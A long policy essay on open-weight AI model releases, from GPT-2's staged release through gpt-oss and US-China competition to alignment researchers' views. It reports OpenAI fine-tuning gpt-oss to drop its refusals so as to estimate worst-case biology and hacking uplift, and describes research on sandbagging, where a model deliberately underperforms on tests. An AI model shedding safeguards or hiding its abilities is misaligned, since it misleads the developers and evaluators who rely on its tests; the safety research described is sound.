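Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, working with Cornell University, tested whether people believed GPT-2's writing. They had the model continue a real New York Times article, picked the most readable attempts and showed them to readers. Readers found text from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. They found text from the two larger versions credible around 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the rate for the real article.

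In a follow-up, Kreps and McCain stopped choosing the best outputs by hand, which is closer to how a spammer would work. The 1.5-billion-parameter version improved on the 774-million one by less than the 774-million one had improved on the 355-million one, which suggested that the final release would add less than the one before. Readers who noticed mistakes often explained them away, so better accuracy mattered less than one might expect.

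OpenAI's simplest detector of machine-written text classified 88% of texts correctly when the artificial ones came from the smallest version of GPT-2, but only 74% when they came from the largest. Guessing would give 50%. A more advanced detector, adapted from a model called RoBERTa, reached about 95% for the largest version.

OpenAI tested the detector on equal numbers of human and artificial texts, so its accuracy is less reassuring for websites where most posts are human. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 posts on a website are artificial, and that the detector is right 95% of the time for both kinds. It would catch 95 artificial posts and wrongly flag 495 human ones, so about five in six flagged posts would be human. Solaiman and colleagues expected websites to keep relying on other signs of abuse, such as many accounts sharing one internet address.

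The detection work also weakened one argument for publishing the weights. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built GROVER, a similar model that wrote fake news, and argued that the best defence against such a model was the model itself. Solaiman and colleagues found instead that RoBERTa, which does not generate text in the way GPT-2 does, was a better detector than a GPT-2 of the same size. Defenders still needed samples of GPT-2's writing, but OpenAI could publish those without the weights.

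Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing. The model quickly picked up each ideology and, when prompted, wrote text consistent with it. Fine-tuning also made its output much harder for the detector GROVER to recognise. GROVER still caught a small share of it and almost never flagged human writing, so a moderator would have grounds for suspicion if even one or two per cent of an account's posts were flagged.

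OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2 on websites and forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. It found people discussing misuse, but no direct misuse and no sign that anyone was writing the code for it. They seemed to have little technical skill, and the talk had declined by May. By November, OpenAI had concluded that less skilled abusers were a less immediate threat than it had thought. It acknowledged that it could not see the activity of governments or sophisticated criminals, who were best able to misuse the model.

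OpenAI also knew that withholding the largest version would not stop the technology from spreading. A student in Munich had replicated GPT-2 but decided not to publish the model, and a group at Brown University had published a similar one, partly to show that it could be done. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that motivated people could replicate the work whatever OpenAI did. This was in effect a marginal-risk argument, made more than four years before Kapoor and colleagues set out their method.

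### Was it publicity?

The day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academics who worked on language had reacted mostly negatively. They said the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract media attention.

Packt Hub collected some of the criticism from Twitter, where Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing science. Mark Riedl, another AI researcher, called GPT-2 good work but said that withholding it exaggerated its importance, prevented others from replicating it and let OpenAI talk about saving the world. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended withholding the model, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that AI research could not continue sustainably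 unless researchers considered how people would misuse their models.

The 2019 results bear on both sides' factual claims but do not settle what OpenAI's motives were. The Cornell study suggests that GPT-2's best text could pass for journalism, so OpenAI's worry about misuse had some basis. But OpenAI thought that press coverage of its announcement had prompted the discussion of misuse on forums, so a quieter release might have attracted less interest from the people the company was worried about.

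The lack of misuse may mean that GPT-2 was never dangerous or that the delay gave people time to prepare. Nobody can tell which, because nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had published the whole model at once.

Staged release also works only if the developer can keep the unreleased weights secret. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI tried something similar with Stable Diffusion in 2022, offering the image generator as a hosted service before publishing the weights. The weights leaked 12 days later.

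### Closing GPT-3 and GPT-4

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, had 175 billion weights, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI offered it through an API and did not publish the weights. It said that selling access would help pay for its research, that few people could run so large a model themselves, and that it could respond to misuse more easily by controlling access. A few months later it licensed GPT-3 exclusively to Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in the company.

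OpenAI went further with GPT-4 in March 2023 and withheld the model's size, training data and training methods, citing the competitive landscape and the safety implications of such models. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time, though he expected safety to become more important. Asked about OpenAI's earlier openness, he said, "Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that it made no sense to publish AI if it was going to become extremely powerful, and that this would be obvious to everyone within a few years.

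Sutskever's argument was about future models, so it does little to explain why OpenAI kept its old ones closed. By 2024 anyone could download models much better than GPT-3, so publishing GPT-3 would have added almost no risk, but OpenAI still kept it closed. OpenAI had released the weights of Whisper, a speech-recognition model, in 2022, so it was not opposed to publishing weights in general. Commercial interest explains this pattern better than safety does, though the cost of preparing an old model for publication may also have played a part.

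### Altman's change of direction

On 31 January 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered questions on Reddit. He said he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source and needed a different strategy. He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that the issue was not its highest priority. He also praised DeepSeek's model and predicted that OpenAI would have a smaller lead than in previous years.

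Two months later, Altman announced that OpenAI would publish an open-weight model. In July, as Özcan and colleagues note, the company delayed the release to run more safety tests.

OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 in two sizes. The larger has about 117 billion weights, 78 times as many as the largest GPT-2, and runs on a single data-centre chip. The smaller runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. Ruiz and Patel emphasise in *OpenAI’s open-source models available on IBM watsonx.ai* that businesses can run the models on their own machines without limits on commercial use.

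According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the unmodified larger model did not reach the company's "High" level of danger in any category. OpenAI then asked two more questions:

- Could an attacker retrain the model until it reached High in biology or hacking?
- Would publishing it significantly advance the biological abilities of open models?

A model is High in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what the novice could get elsewhere. Reaching that threshold was a realistic possibility, because OpenAI had treated one of its closed products, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology a month earlier.

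### How OpenAI made its own model more dangerous

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes an attacker who has technical skill, good training software, access to specialist data and millions of dollars for computing, but who lacks the means to build such a model from scratch. The researchers then did what this attacker might do.

OpenAI's researchers began by rewarding the larger gpt-oss model for answering harmful requests. It soon refused almost none of them and scored about as well as before on a test of general science. For biology, they also trained it to search the web and gave it expert questions, along with laboratory procedures to which they had added mistakes. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions and blocked websites that contained solutions.

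After the biology training, the model beat OpenAI's estimate of expert performance on written questions about biological threats, but not on troubleshooting laboratory work.

| Biology test | Expert score | Retrained gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | about 20% | above |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical knowledge | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' most common answers | between the two |
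| Finding mistakes in published procedures | 42% for the median expert | below |
| Finding mistakes in unpublished procedures | 36.4% for a strong individual | below |

OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below High. The retrained model did worse on every test except the multiple-choice one, where it was one point ahead. The model card puts o3 ahead on that test too, probably because OpenAI used a slightly different version of gpt-oss for the card. SecureBio ran four other biology tests and found the retrained model about level with o3 on average, and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 when both could search the web.

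The hacking training had little effect. The retrained model scored three points below o3 on professional-level puzzles, and its improvement over the original was small enough that it could have been chance. No model, including o3, completed any of five simulated networks without hints. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

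OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved some other biology data. The halving seems to have made little difference. gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. The researchers took this as a sign that attackers might gain little by putting the data back. The result also suggests that halving the data is too weak to protect a published model.

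OpenAI admitted that it might have underestimated the worst case. Its training sets were small, its tools were simple, and it did not try restoring the filtered material.

### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review its method. The reviewers saw an early draft and unpublished details of the training data, and had an hour to question the researchers. OpenAI acted on 11 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as most urgent.

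Some of these mattered. OpenAI added more training on faulty laboratory procedures and created the test that uses unpublished procedures, which the model could not have seen. It also updated an outdated virology test.

One of the reviewers' three urgent recommendations that OpenAI rejected was to count a closed model's refusals as failures when comparing it with gpt-oss. OpenAI instead used a version of o3 that did not refuse biology requests, to represent someone who had got around o3's safeguards. This assumes that attackers can already get around them. If the safeguards stop some attackers, gpt-oss would add more risk than the comparison suggests. OpenAI replied that the change would have revealed little, because most of its test questions were harmless in themselves and closed models rarely refused them. That is a fair answer about those tests, but it doesn't show what closed models would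 refuse to do for a real attacker.

The reviewers advised on the method, but OpenAI made the decision. Its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High capability in biology or hacking.

### The reasoning of 2019 and 2025

| | GPT-2 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Feared harm | Fake news, impersonation, spam | Biological threats, major cyberattacks |
| Assumed attacker | Anyone from amateurs to governments | A skilled group with millions of dollars |
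| Main evidence | Studies of GPT-2 and monitoring of forums | Malicious retraining before release |
| Comparison | Smaller versions and outsiders' copies | o3 and three Chinese open models |
| Limit | No fixed threshold | Below High |
| Release | Four sizes over nine months | Two sizes on one day |

OpenAI's method for deciding whether to release a model improved a great deal between 2019 and 2025. In 2019 it acknowledged that it had no agreed way to weigh harms against benefits. By 2025 it had a written threshold and tested what an attacker could make the model do by retraining it. But it no longer used the early stages of a release to learn about the later ones. A staged release can reveal uses that nobody expected, as well as the abilities a developer would think to test for when retraining a model in private.

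In both cases OpenAI accepted that a publisher should look for danger before releasing weights. It delayed the release of GPT-2 in 2019 because of a concern it had not tested. It published the gpt-oss weights in 2025 because the result of its worst-case testing fell below its limit.

### Evidence or Chinese competition?

Altman announced the change of direction before anyone had run these tests, so the tests cannot have caused it. They could only have stopped or delayed the release of gpt-oss. If OpenAI had been waiting for evidence that a release would be safe, it could have published GPT-3's weights once better open models existed.

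The change is hard to explain without competition from DeepSeek. Altman made his remark while DeepSeek's success was the main news in AI, and at the launch of gpt-oss he said he wanted the world to build on open AI made in the United States and based on democratic values. Neither fact proves his motive, and he may have doubted OpenAI's policy for some time. Sutskever's departure in 2024 had also removed one prominent opponent of openness.

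Chinese models released while OpenAI was testing gpt-oss also lowered the marginal risk of publishing it. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the retrained gpt-oss was generally better. Moonshot AI and Alibaba then released Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which OpenAI found did about as well as gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. OpenAI could then say more confidently that publishing gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do.

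OpenAI's researchers recognised that the risks from a series of such releases could add up, and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well. OpenAI's first question concerned absolute risk, since its answer did not depend on what Chinese companies had published.

The change was also narrower than Altman's phrase suggests. OpenAI mainly changed its view of whether to publish models below the frontier. Two days after releasing gpt-oss, it released GPT-5, a much stronger model, and did not publish its weights. Sutskever had objected to publishing extremely powerful AI, and a company could agree with him about its best models while publishing a weaker one.

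### After gpt-oss

In October 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard, a version of the gpt-oss models that checks whether content breaks rules the user has written. In July 2026 the company signed a letter about open-weight models.

The next month, on 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch of GLM-5.3. He warned that open-weight models whose hacking skills match or nearly match the best would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

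Brockman's warning is consistent with OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss, which could not complete a simulated attack unaided. GLM-5.3 was far better at hacking than earlier open models, and would probably have failed OpenAI's second question if that question had covered hacking as well as biology. But OpenAI competes with Z.AI, and the warning came only weeks after OpenAI's own closed models had broken into Hugging Face. Z.AI's two-week delay in publishing the weights also resembled OpenAI's caution in 2019.

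OpenAI has concentrated on closed products since then. Its release list shows four products between 29 September and 4 November 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, and describes none as open-weight.

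## How did DeepSeek and Qwen change the American argument?

In 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Meta because it was then the main source of capable open weights. SB 1047 also targeted companies that an American state could hold to account. In January 2025 DeepSeek published a model close to the best American ones, and over the next year and a half Chinese companies became the leading suppliers of capable open-weight models. American officials could still decide what American companies might publish, but that no longer determined what people could download. Politicians in Washington began arguing less about whether publishing weights was safe and more about whose open models the world would use.

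### DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, under a licence that permits almost any use. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. On several tests of mathematics and programming it did about as well as OpenAI's o1, then one of the best closed models. DeepSeek had said that the final training run of R1's underlying model cost only about $5.6 million in computing, excluding salaries and earlier experiments. On 27 January, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value, and President Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry.

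Officials reacted first to DeepSeek's app and online service. The Pentagon's information systems agency began blocking access on 28 January, and the Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department barred DeepSeek from government devices, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. Texas, New York and Virginia imposed limits by executive action. Lawmakers in Georgia and Kansas proposed banning other Chinese models from state devices too, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). One fear was that people's prompts would end up on servers in China, which does not happen when someone runs R1 on their own computer.

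Federal officials had already started using published weights as a baseline. In the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued a rule that limited exports of the weights of the most capable closed models. It exempted all published weights and any closed model less capable than the best open-weight model. A stronger open model from any country would therefore have loosened the controls on closed models. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

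### Qwen's downloads and derivatives

Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, got less press attention than R1, but developers built on it far more widely. It comes in many sizes, some small enough for a laptop. Alibaba published these totals in 2025:

| Qwen, according to Alibaba | Downloads | Derivative models |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | over 300 million | over 100,000 |
| September 2025 | over 600 million | over 170,000 |

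A derivative is a model made by altering another one. The totals overstate how widely models are used, because an automated system may download the same model every time it starts, and many derivatives are only compressed copies. Comparisons between countries are more useful, since the same problems affect both countries' figures. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of downloads of new open models in the year to August 2025, compared with about 16% for American developers.

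By 2026 there was also evidence from paying customers. Uren (2026), *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, reports that in August, 60% of the requests Americans sent through OpenRouter, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter passes requests on to many companies' models. A similar service from Vercel recorded 54% for open-weight models on 25 August, according to *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Customers of these services tend to be developers who compare prices, so the figures probably overstate open models' share of all American AI use, but they also leave out everyone who runs a model privately.

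### The ATOM Project and the AI Action Plan

In August 2025 Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, launched the ATOM (American Truly Open Models) Project. He argued that researchers and start-ups build on the best open models they can get, that those were increasingly Chinese, and that the United States was losing its place as the centre of open AI research. He called for an American laboratory devoted to training open models, with at least 10,000 of the most advanced chips.

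American researchers can download Qwen for free, but they depend on Chinese companies continuing to publish, which those companies or their government could end. Chinese developers also rarely publish their training data, so their models are less useful to scientists than "truly open" ones would be. These points concern the benefit that Lambert said the United States might lose, not the danger of publishing weights. Someone could accept them and still think that some models are too dangerous to publish.

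The Trump administration had made a similar case two weeks earlier in *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025). The plan's passage on open models first lists benefits that the alliance of 2023 would have recognised, such as independence from a single provider, privacy and academic research. The administration then argued that open models could become global standards in business and research, which gave them "geostrategic value", and that the country needed leading open models "founded on American values".

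The plan let developers decide whether to publish their models. Officials were to help start-ups and academics get computing power and to encourage smaller businesses to adopt open models. Elsewhere in the plan, the administration asked CAISI to evaluate leading models for national security risks and to check Chinese models for censorship and propaganda. But the passage on open models set no level of danger at which a developer should withhold a model. A year earlier, the NTIA had centred its recommendations on such thresholds.

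Competition with China was already part of the argument in 2024, when Zuckerberg cited it and the NTIA warned that a ban might drive developers abroad. At the time, supporters of restrictions could answer that the best open models were American, so American rules would limit what everyone could download. That answer became much weaker after DeepSeek released R1.

### Why Chinese weights lower the marginal risk of American ones

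If people can already download a Chinese model, an American model of the same ability gives criminals little that they did not have. OpenAI used this reasoning in 2025 when it compared gpt-oss with three Chinese models. It is sound, but it supports a narrower conclusion than many people draw from it. An invented example shows where it stops:

| Open models available for download | Serious hacking attacks per year |
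|---|---|
| None of this ability | 100 |
| A capable Chinese model | 130 |
| The Chinese model and an equal American one | 131 |
| The Chinese model and a stronger American one | 145 |

The equally capable American model adds one attack, for a total of 131. If the government had decided to tolerate no more than 120, that total would be unacceptable even though the American company added only one of the attacks. But withholding the American model would bring the total down only to 130. Someone who thinks 130 is too many should therefore look for measures that affect all of the attacks, such as faster software repair or an agreement with China. The small marginal risk is a good reason not to single out the American company.

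The table also shows a tension between two common arguments, that an American release is nearly harmless because equivalent Chinese models exist and that the United States needs *leading* open models. A model that leads in hacking ability adds 15 attacks in the example, because nothing equivalent is available. Developers could avoid the problem by competing on price, reliability, trust, or abilities that are of no use to an attacker, such as handling customer complaints. But Z.AI's surprise at GLM-5.3's hacking ability suggests that developers may not be able to separate these abilities from hacking.

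The baseline also depends partly on what American companies do. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that Chinese companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale, and named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. If the agencies are right, Chinese open models get some of their ability from American closed ones. An American company that says "the Chinese would have published this anyway" may then be citing a model trained partly on the output of its own products.

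### Kimi K3 and the exemption from federal testing

Kimi K3 revived the question of restrictions in July 2026. The Trump administration weighed action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot AI of illegally acquiring Nvidia's advanced chips. Dozens of technology companies signed a letter against restrictions, and Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever wanted a ban.

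A ban on Chinese models could have meant stopping government agencies from using them, forbidding American businesses to use them, or punishing the companies that make them. A ban would reduce American dependence on Chinese models, but it would hardly affect criminals abroad, or those at home who were willing to ignore it.

The administration did not announce a ban, and it left open models out of its new tests. In June Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary programme in which companies would submit their most advanced models for government review. On 4 August, officials told companies at a closed meeting that the tests would not cover Chinese open-weight models, according to unnamed sources in a Bloomberg story carried by The Straits Times, *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model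 review*, reported instead that the exemption covered open models made by American companies. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that it covered open models in general. All three reports can be right if the exemption covers every open-weight model. Hess also reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, so outsiders could not check its scope.

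The exemption probably matters less for Chinese models than the headlines suggested. The programme was voluntary, so no Chinese developer would have had to take part. CAISI can also test any published model without the developer's permission, and it assessed GLM-5.3 the following month. The exemption matters more for a future American open-weight model. Review before release is most useful when the release can't be reversed, yet the programme would exempt open-weight models and cover closed ones, which developers can withdraw.

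The administration defended its position on competitive grounds. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that open-source AI had a "tremendous role" and that a regulatory regime would "strangle growth, development and innovation". A review that bound only American open-weight developers would slow them down without constraining their Chinese rivals. This objection does not explain why a voluntary review would do much harm.

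### Restrictions on buying and using Chinese models

The government continued to allow the release of weights but restricted their use in its own offices. Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and other companies' products built on DeepSeek, and to remove them from their systems. ExecutiveGov dates the order to 24 July 2026, while CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates Mullin's letter to 26 June. The department published the order on 20 October. Agencies can ask for exceptions, and the order does not cover national security systems.

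Mullin's reasons mostly concern DeepSeek's own service. He wrote that DeepSeek stores data in China, where the state has wide powers to obtain it, and that it collects personal information when people open accounts. CyberScoop noted that some of his privacy concerns could also apply to American models. Those privacy concerns do not apply when an agency runs DeepSeek's weights on its own machines, but the order forbids that too. Banning that use would need a different justification, such as hidden behaviour in the model or reluctance to support a rival's industry.

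The House subcommittee on commerce, manufacturing and trade approved the Open-Source AI Leadership Act on 1 September. Its sponsor, Rep. Gabe Evans (2026), a Colorado Republican, says it would direct the Commerce Department to identify and help remove barriers to adopting American open models. The department would also assess models from "foreign adversary" countries for censorship, weak safeguards, risks to personal data, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It would publish the findings with a comparison of the cost, adoption and performance of foreign and American models.

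The comparison could produce some of the evidence the dispute has lacked. But the bill, as Evans describes it, asks for a risk assessment of foreign models only. Weak safeguards help a criminal as much in an American model as in a Chinese one, and estimating what an American release adds would require testing both. Global Times called the bill a double standard because it promotes open models while publicising the risks of those made elsewhere. That description is fair, though Global Times is a state newspaper and not a neutral source.

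### The House committees' report

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. The committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, had started the investigation in April. They examined three American companies. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, DoorDash had deployed several families of Chinese models, and Anysphere had built the coding model in its Cursor product on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5.

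Uren writes that all three companies said they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Through an online service, an American model can cost up to 30 times as much per token as a Chinese one. The committees concluded that the United States had no open-weight alternative "at the price and performance the market demands".

Garbarino and Moolenaar compare Chinese AI models to telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned in 2012 that the equipment was a threat, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen argue that models are worse, because developers can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products without disclosing where they came from.

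The comparison is persuasive about how dependence develops but weaker about its consequences. A business that runs a copy of Kimi on its own servers can keep using it even if Moonshot AI disappears, and the chairmen themselves say that replacing a model can take months, compared with years for the equipment. Dependence would matter more for access to future versions. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Khan had warned about this pattern of opening and then closing in 2024.

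The committees' security claims are more mixed. They cite the evidence on GLM-5.3's hacking ability and a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Both concern misuse, which has little to do with whether Airbnb uses Qwen. The committees also say that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. Uren replies that any AI system may have undetected problems and that companies should take precautions wherever the model comes from. DoorDash told the committees that it treats a model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted. A hidden flaw in a Chinese model is a real possibility, but the claim that tests may miss it is very hard to disprove, and Mozilla had objected to similar arguments against open models in general.

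Several of the committees' 12 recommendations would restrict the use of Chinese models. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* lists a ban on the models in federal systems and contract work, their removal from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and a bar on buying them with federal cybersecurity grants. The committees also wanted the government to help American companies publish weights, through a "national American open-weight initiative" that would combine public computing power, shared testing and "lawful access" to leading American models for training, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. They did not propose to stop American companies from publishing weights.

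The last item would be a large change, because it seems to mean letting American open-weight developers learn from the best closed models with permission, while punishing Chinese companies for doing so without it. It could deliberately narrow the gap between open and closed models. If it put American open models ahead of Chinese ones, the American models' marginal risk would rise too.

Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". SpaceX, which bought Cursor in August, develops the Grok models, so it also had a commercial reason to switch.

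### Who gains from the competition argument?

Critics reply that the competition argument serves companies that sell chips and cloud computing. Artzi pointed out that Nvidia gains when many firms train and run models, whichever country the models come from. Microsoft and Google, which signed the July letter, sell cloud computing. A public computing programme would also have to buy or rent its machines from a supplier.

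Nvidia's dealings with China give the criticism some force. After months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia said it later halted H200 shipments to China. Still, Nvidia was defending open models in Washington while seeking to supply Alibaba, the maker of Qwen. Huang responds that selling to China keeps its developers dependent on American technology.

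Not everyone who makes the argument does so to help chip sellers. Lambert worked for a non-profit, and the House committees want tighter chip controls as well as American open models, although those controls would reduce Nvidia's sales. The criticism is strongest as a reason to check the argument's premises. One premise is that people who adopt a country's models will come to depend on that country. Researchers could test this by looking at how often companies switch models, what switching costs them, and whether Qwen users buy more from Alibaba's cloud service.

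### China's own debate

*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes a Chinese government whose position on open weights is less settled than Americans often assume. The House Homeland Security Committee calls the distribution of open weights a deliberate Chinese strategy. It cites a State Council instruction to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

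In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing in AI. But he then said countries should keep AI secure and controllable, and he closed by calling for better measures against loss of control. Webster points out that the phrase about openness dates from a 2017 plan, before large language models, and that Chinese regulations routinely give development and security equal emphasis. He concludes that officials have not yet decided how to balance the two.

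Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, so Webster infers that it did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Openness has brought China prestige and put its technology into products around the world. It also helps start-ups that lack the chips to serve many customers themselves, and undercuts expensive American models.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would cause a change, because the state already monitors the platforms they would need to use to reach people, and the largest models need millions of dollars of hardware. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests could cause one. When he wrote in mid-August, the American and British institutes had rated the hacking ability of recent Chinese models well below that of the best closed ones. GLM-5.3 was a harder case, and Z.AI still published its weights.

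An American company that expects Chinese developers to publish an equal model soon is forecasting Beijing's policy. If China closed its best models, nobody could assume that stronger open ones would follow. American open models would then add more risk, but would also do more for people who cannot afford closed ones.

### After the midterm elections

Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Garbarino and Moolenaar will lose their chairmanships in January, so their successors will largely determine what happens to their recommendations.

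The parties already agree on part of the agenda. Lau and colleagues report that leaders of both supported adding chip export controls to the annual defence bill. On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule meant to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. These measures are intended to slow the development of Chinese models, the only stage at which American policy can affect them much.

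Democrats' plans for American open weights are less clear. Incoming committee leaders have promised to investigate Nvidia, chip exports and AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have the power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. For an open-weight model, such an order would have to come before release to be fully effective.

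According to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), Republicans hope to pass a bill before the new Congress meets that would set up CAISI by law and give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. The money would pay for more of the tests on which any estimate of marginal risk depends. Dille (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, that the Business Software Alliance had asked lawmakers to protect access to open-weight models because they lower costs across the economy. Any bill that has not become law when the new Congress opens on 3 January 2027 will lapse, including the Open-Source AI Leadership Act.

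## Why did some alignment researchers soften their opposition?

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and many of them worry most about a future system that nobody can control. Millidge (2023) wrote in *Open source AI has been vital for alignment* that they commonly believed publishing models does more harm than good. He argued the opposite, and wrote that his own view had been "slowly shifting" during that year.

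Millidge is the only alignment researcher known to have reported such a change. Others have defended open weights up to some level of danger without saying that they used to oppose them. This is far too little evidence to show a trend, and the forums where these researchers write are a poor sample of the field. LessWrong's *Open Source AI* page, which collects the forum's posts on the subject, was still a stub in autumn 2025.

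Some prominent people have not softened their opposition. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Canadian members of parliament that openly releasing increasingly capable models could create an unstable world, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. But even he wanted developers to publish every model that does not pose such risks.

### Research that needs weights

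Someone who uses a model through an API sees only its inputs and outputs, which is not enough for several kinds of safety research. Interpretability researchers study how a model's internal calculations produce its answers, so they have to see those calculations. Other researchers alter the calculations while the model runs, or retrain the model, to find out whether a harmful tendency grows or disappears. Some deliberately build a model with a flaw and then test whether anyone can detect it.

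Millidge asked what would have happened if a 2019 decree had banned publishing large new models. Researchers could still have studied BERT, an early language model from Google, and some older image-recognition systems. But they would have lost almost all the later interpretability work on language models, which relied mostly on GPT-2 and Llama.

He also argued that universities and hobbyists could supply far more interpretability and alignment researchers than the largest AI companies, which he estimated had no more than about 50 each and a few hundred at most in total. These outside researchers might be less productive individually, but they would try a wider range of ideas, because teams at the big companies follow one another's work closely.

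Several recent studies fit his description. In UK AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging*, from December 2025, researchers tested ten ways of detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. One team built sandbagging models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and another team tried to identify them. Using one base model made the sandbaggers less varied, and ten test models and a single team of detectors were too few to give any quantitative guarantee. Sandbagging matters for release decisions because a model that hides what it can do would mislead a developer who relies on tests.

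A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* describes another experiment, in which researchers retrained models to write insecure code and the models then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. The effect appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers retrained through the company's API, and in an open-weight Qwen model. Outsiders can repeat the experiment on Qwen, and on GPT-4o for as long as OpenAI offers it, but they can examine the internal workings only of Qwen.

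*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* also credits DeepSeek's R1 with allowing independent safety research on a model close to the best of its time.

The British government's institute, UK AISI, has said much the same. Its *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls such systems "the lifeblood of open research and innovation in AI", while warning of their unique risks. In its July 2026 report on the cyber gap, AISI wrote that some safety research requires weights, including part of its own Model Transparency team's work. AISI has no obvious reason to exaggerate this need, since it gets special access to closed models and has measured the dangers of open ones.

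### Smaller models and vetted access

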